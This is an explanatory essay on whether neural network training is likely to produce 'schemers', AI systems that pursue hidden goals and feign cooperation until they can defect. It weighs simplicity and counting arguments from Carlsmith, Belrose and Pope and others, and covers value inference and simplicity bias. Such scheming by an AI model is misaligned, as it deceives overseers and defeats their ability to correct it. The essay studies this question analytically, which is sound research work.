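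Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by counting the parameters a network uses to store an algorithm. A network has a limited number of parameters, so storing its goal in fewer of them leaves more for earning reward. This measure doesn't require choosing a programming language, but it depends on the network's architecture instead.

Schemers also may not be simpler overall, because they have to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may take extra parameters as well as extra time. Carlsmith expects the extra time to count against schemers more than their simple goals count in their favor, but isn't sure that either matters much. And if training favors simple patterns because patterns in the world tend to be simple, that is no reason to expect it to favor simple goals, since a goal such as making paperclips isn't true or false.

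### A gap of a few bits

Suppose a goal's description consists of an object and a time span. Specifying paperclips takes 10 bits, and specifying gold coins takes 12. In the first language, goals apply to all of time unless six more bits restrict them to the current episode. In the second, goals apply only to the current episode unless six more bits extend them to all of time.

| | First language | Second language |
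|---|---|---|
| Paperclips over all time | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| Gold coins in this episode | 18 bits | 12 bits |
| Odds, if each extra bit halves the probability | 256 to 1 in favor of paperclips | 16 to 1 in favor of gold coins |

The odds change by a factor of 2¹², the most that two six-bit translations between the languages allow. More training doesn't help an ideal Bayesian choose between these two goals, because both systems collect the coins.

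A larger difference in description length can remain when the language changes. Suppose that in one language a complete statement of what the designers want takes 10,000 bits and "paperclips over all time" takes 50. If that language and a second one can each emulate the other with 100 bits, the paperclip goal is shorter in both.

But in Hubinger's analysis, the system already has a detailed world model. If that model includes a representation of what the designers want, the goal only has to point to it. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits, whether the concept is paperclips or what the designers want. The difference is then a few bits again, and which goal takes fewer bits depends on how the network organizes its concepts.

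### Counting goals

Carlsmith puts more weight on a related argument based on the number of goals rather than their simplicity. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. In the case of scheming, the argument is that many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so training will probably produce a schemer.

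Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument, which treats every goal that earns high reward as equally likely. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step can rule out half the possibilities. A hundred extra steps would then offset the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version more persuasive. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good account of why training would avoid it.

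In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize. They describe a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. After 992 training examples, 19,999^99,999,008 functions are still consistent with the data. Networks do learn to add, even though nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the remaining problems.

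Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives each outcome equal probability, so its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. The probability of rolling a six is 1/6 if we count the six faces of the die, but 1/2 if we count only "six" and "not six". They conclude that the hazy version of the counting argument fails too, because the set of "ways" it counts is ill-defined. They put the probability that schemers emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

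Several replies under the essay defend a weighted count. One suggests counting parameter settings instead of functions, since simple functions correspond to more settings. Another describes counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing, because a short specification leaves more bits free to take any value, just as a short program is the start of more of the coin-flip tapes that define a universal prior. Such a count therefore depends on the description language as much as a simplicity argument does.

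The weighted count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. A program that memorizes the training examples has to store 992 answers of about 14 bits each, or about 14,000 bits in total. A program that adds might need 500 bits. No ordinary change of language could reverse this gap. (A program that adds correctly except in some easily described case is only slightly longer, but the case has to be rare to avoid all 992 examples.)

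This also answers a second parody by Belrose and Pope, in which a network that fails to generalize is supposedly simpler than one that generalizes, because it can give the same answer to every problem outside the training set. That constant answer is short to describe, but the program also needs the training answers, or a list of the problems to treat differently.

The training data don't create a similar gap between schemers and other systems. A schemer doesn't need to memorize the right answers, because it can work them out and has a reason to give them. So the success of neural networks at addition refutes the unweighted count but doesn't show which goal is shorter in the relevant description language.

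The participants also disagree about a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues. A network learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right edge of the level, and it learned to go right instead of toward the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem. One participant takes this as evidence that networks don't end up with some bizarre goal from among the many that fit. Another replies that this network could not have schemed, and that if a system can scheme, nearly any goal fits its training data. The experiment is consistent with both views, because moving the coin separates two goals only if they lead to different behavior.

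### Separating values from mistakes

A similar problem arises when an AI system tries to learn what a person wants by watching them. People make mistakes, so their behavior depends both on their values and on how well they pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a preference for simple explanations can separate a person's values from how well they pursue them.

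Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's values by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation can't help.

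Every reward function belongs to some pair that explains π, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. We might hope that simplicity would rule out such explanations. But three of them are very simple once we have π:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces π.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. R gives 1 to the action that π chooses and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
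- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. R gives −1 to the action that π chooses and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

We can compute π from any pair that explains it by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn π into any of the three explanations above. If these two steps add at most 50 bits, each of the three is within 50 bits of the shortest possible explanation. The correct pair can therefore be at most 50 bits shorter than any of them, and may be much longer.

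Simplicity also fails to separate a person's values from their opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p, −R) produces the same behavior as (p, R). If adding or removing both signs takes ten bits, the two pairs differ in length by at most ten bits. A simplicity prior can then favor either the correct values or their opposite, by at most about 1,000 to 1.

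Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these conversions never add more than c bits, and their proofs hold for every such language. A modest change of language makes little difference. Suppose a language is 50-reasonable, and it and a second language can each emulate the other with 20 bits. In the second language, we can translate a pair into the first, convert it there, and translate it back, which adds at most 20 + 50 + 20 = 90 bits. The second language is therefore 90-reasonable, and the three bad explanations are still within 90 bits of the shortest one.

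The result does not hold for every language. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one in which the string "0" encodes the correct pair and all the other pairs are extremely long. We can build something similar from the machine with a favored predictor. Suppose the correct pair takes 1,500 bits on an ordinary machine U. The new machine could print that pair after reading a 0 and run U after reading a 1. The correct pair would then take one bit and the opposite pair would still take about 1,500, so the language isn't c-reasonable for any small c. But a designer who could build this machine would already know the person's values.

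Both results have short proofs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the correct pair is longer than the three bad explanations. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about which choices are irrational, so the correct pair probably contains information that isn't in π. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity still can't separate values from their opposite.

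They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. A designer could build these assumptions into the reference machine, but could not get them from observed behavior and a general preference for simplicity.

### What neural networks find simple

Belrose and Pope point out that short descriptions are more probable only in a language that gives short codes to probable hypotheses. For a trained network, the relevant language therefore depends on the architecture and training method, and researchers can study that language through experiments.

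One experiment shows that networks can represent bad solutions but training usually avoids them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who changed the training objective to also reward mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though its path through parameter space passed close to many of the bad solutions.

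The 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues shows how strongly networks favor compressible yes-or-no functions before training, when their parameters are random. According to Sterkenburg, the study used a fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by exploiting repeated patterns. A function with a complexity of k bits had a probability of roughly 2^(−k). The result depended little on the distribution from which the parameters were drawn, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

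Functions of seven yes-or-no inputs show how strong this bias is. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions. If all functions were equally probable, the one that always outputs "no" would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39). But if its complexity is ten bits under the compression measure, a random network computes it about once in a thousand tries.

These results are about random networks, but trained ones may behave similarly. Carlsmith cites a 2020 paper by Mingard and colleagues suggesting that, at least in some settings, training resembles drawing random networks until one fits the data. In that case, the starting bias also determines which function training is likely to find among those that fit the data.

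Carlsmith warns that a theoretical link between simplicity and probability can be nearly trivial. For any distribution over functions, we can design a code that gives the probable ones short codewords, which makes them "simple" by construction. The experiment avoids this problem because it measures simplicity with Lempel–Ziv compression, which wasn't designed around the network, so the match it found between simplicity and probability wasn't guaranteed.

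Ebtekar and colleagues survey possible causes of this bias. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's parameter space. Arthur Jacot showed in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, a measure of parameter size in one type of network is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Researchers do not yet know whether practical training methods minimize that measure, or whether the bias extends from small circuits to short programs in general.

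We can't yet tell from this evidence whether training favors schemers, because the experiments compared functions from inputs to outputs, not goals. Belrose and Pope suggest that the known biases count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks work like collections of shallow networks, which would have difficulty carrying out long chains of reasoning. Both arguments are plausible, but the essay gives them only briefly and reports no measurements on systems capable of scheming.

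### Simplicity from geometry

Troiani and Murfet connect description length to the learning coefficient, λ, a measure of simplicity that doesn't start from a programming language. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same behavior. λ works like an effective number of parameters. For ordinary statistical models it is half the actual number, and it can be smaller when many settings fit the data equally well.

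A Bayesian learner with a family of models starts with a distribution over parameter settings and averages their predictions. Troiani and Murfet build a single machine that closely matches this average. It picks a rough parameter setting at random, then adds enough precision before printing the t-th data point that the remaining error changes the logarithm of that point's probability by at most 1/t². The errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.645, or 2.4 bits, however long the data become.

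Every universal machine has a codeword for this machine. So if n data points come independently from a source that meets the theory's conditions, the total loss under a universal prior is at most

nLₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

Lₙ is the average loss of the best parameter setting, and m, the multiplicity, makes a small correction. For a million data points, log₂ n is about 20. Without the correction, a family with λ = 50 therefore requires about 1,000 more bits than if the best setting were known from the start, and one with λ = 500 requires about 10,000 more.

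Changing the reference machine changes only the length of the model's description, which is part of the remainder, so the coefficient of log n stays the same. But the formula gives only an upper bound, since the universal prior may predict the data better with another family of models.

Singular learning theory also suggests how learning could favor one of two solutions that fit the data equally well. Each solution occupies a region of parameter space, and more data rule out more of the settings near it. If the local learning coefficients of two regions differ by 1, a million data points shift a Bayesian learner's odds toward the region with the lower coefficient by a factor of about a million. The network's geometry could then affect the probability of scheming more than the length of the goal when written in Python. To use this argument, we would need to estimate the coefficients for schemers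 and for other systems.

### Language models as universal predictors

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that training a language model approximates a universal prior. The paper considers programs that reproduce a text and then continue it. Each program contains the model's parameters, a compressed version of the text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for the continuation. A model that predicts the text better can compress it more, so lower training loss makes these programs shorter and gives them more weight in the prior.

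A language model's parameters would normally make up most of the program. A billion 16-bit parameters take 16 billion bits to write down. Wan and Mei keep the program short by building the trained parameters into the universal machine. The machine can still be universal, but the language model then approximates the prior of a machine that already contains it. They also show only that the combined weight of these programs rises as the loss falls and never exceeds the universal prior's probability for the text, not that the weight gets close to that probability.

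The same step works for any computable predictor, even one that commits the gambler's fallacy. We need only a universal machine whose first codeword runs the predictor and a search that stops at that codeword. The claim is therefore open to Sterkenburg's objection that the word "approximation" excludes very little. Requiring the predictor to favor simple data does not help, since every predictor favors data that are simple in some code.

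Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in some language. Their standard of accessibility still gives some content to the claim that a system prefers simplicity, because we can ask how much worse the system predicts than the methods that short programs can reach from the observer's information. A fair-coin prior approximates a universal prior in Sterkenburg's sense, but it predicts a long run of zeros far worse than a very short program does.

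By Putnam's argument, no computable system can keep its regret bounded against every computable method, so the comparison has to be a matter of degree. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest aiming for low regret against methods that need much less computation than the system itself. They think modern networks have moved in this direction. In 2024, for example, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network on the output of time-limited random programs so that it would learn to approximate Solomonoff's method on new sequences. But training on such data doesn't by itself determine what a network does with inputs it hasn't seen, so Ebtekar and colleagues propose testing whether successful architectures have a nearly universal bias even before training.

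Such tests could show how well a network predicts compared with simple programs, but not why it predicts well, because a schemer and an honest system that give the same forecasts have the same regret.
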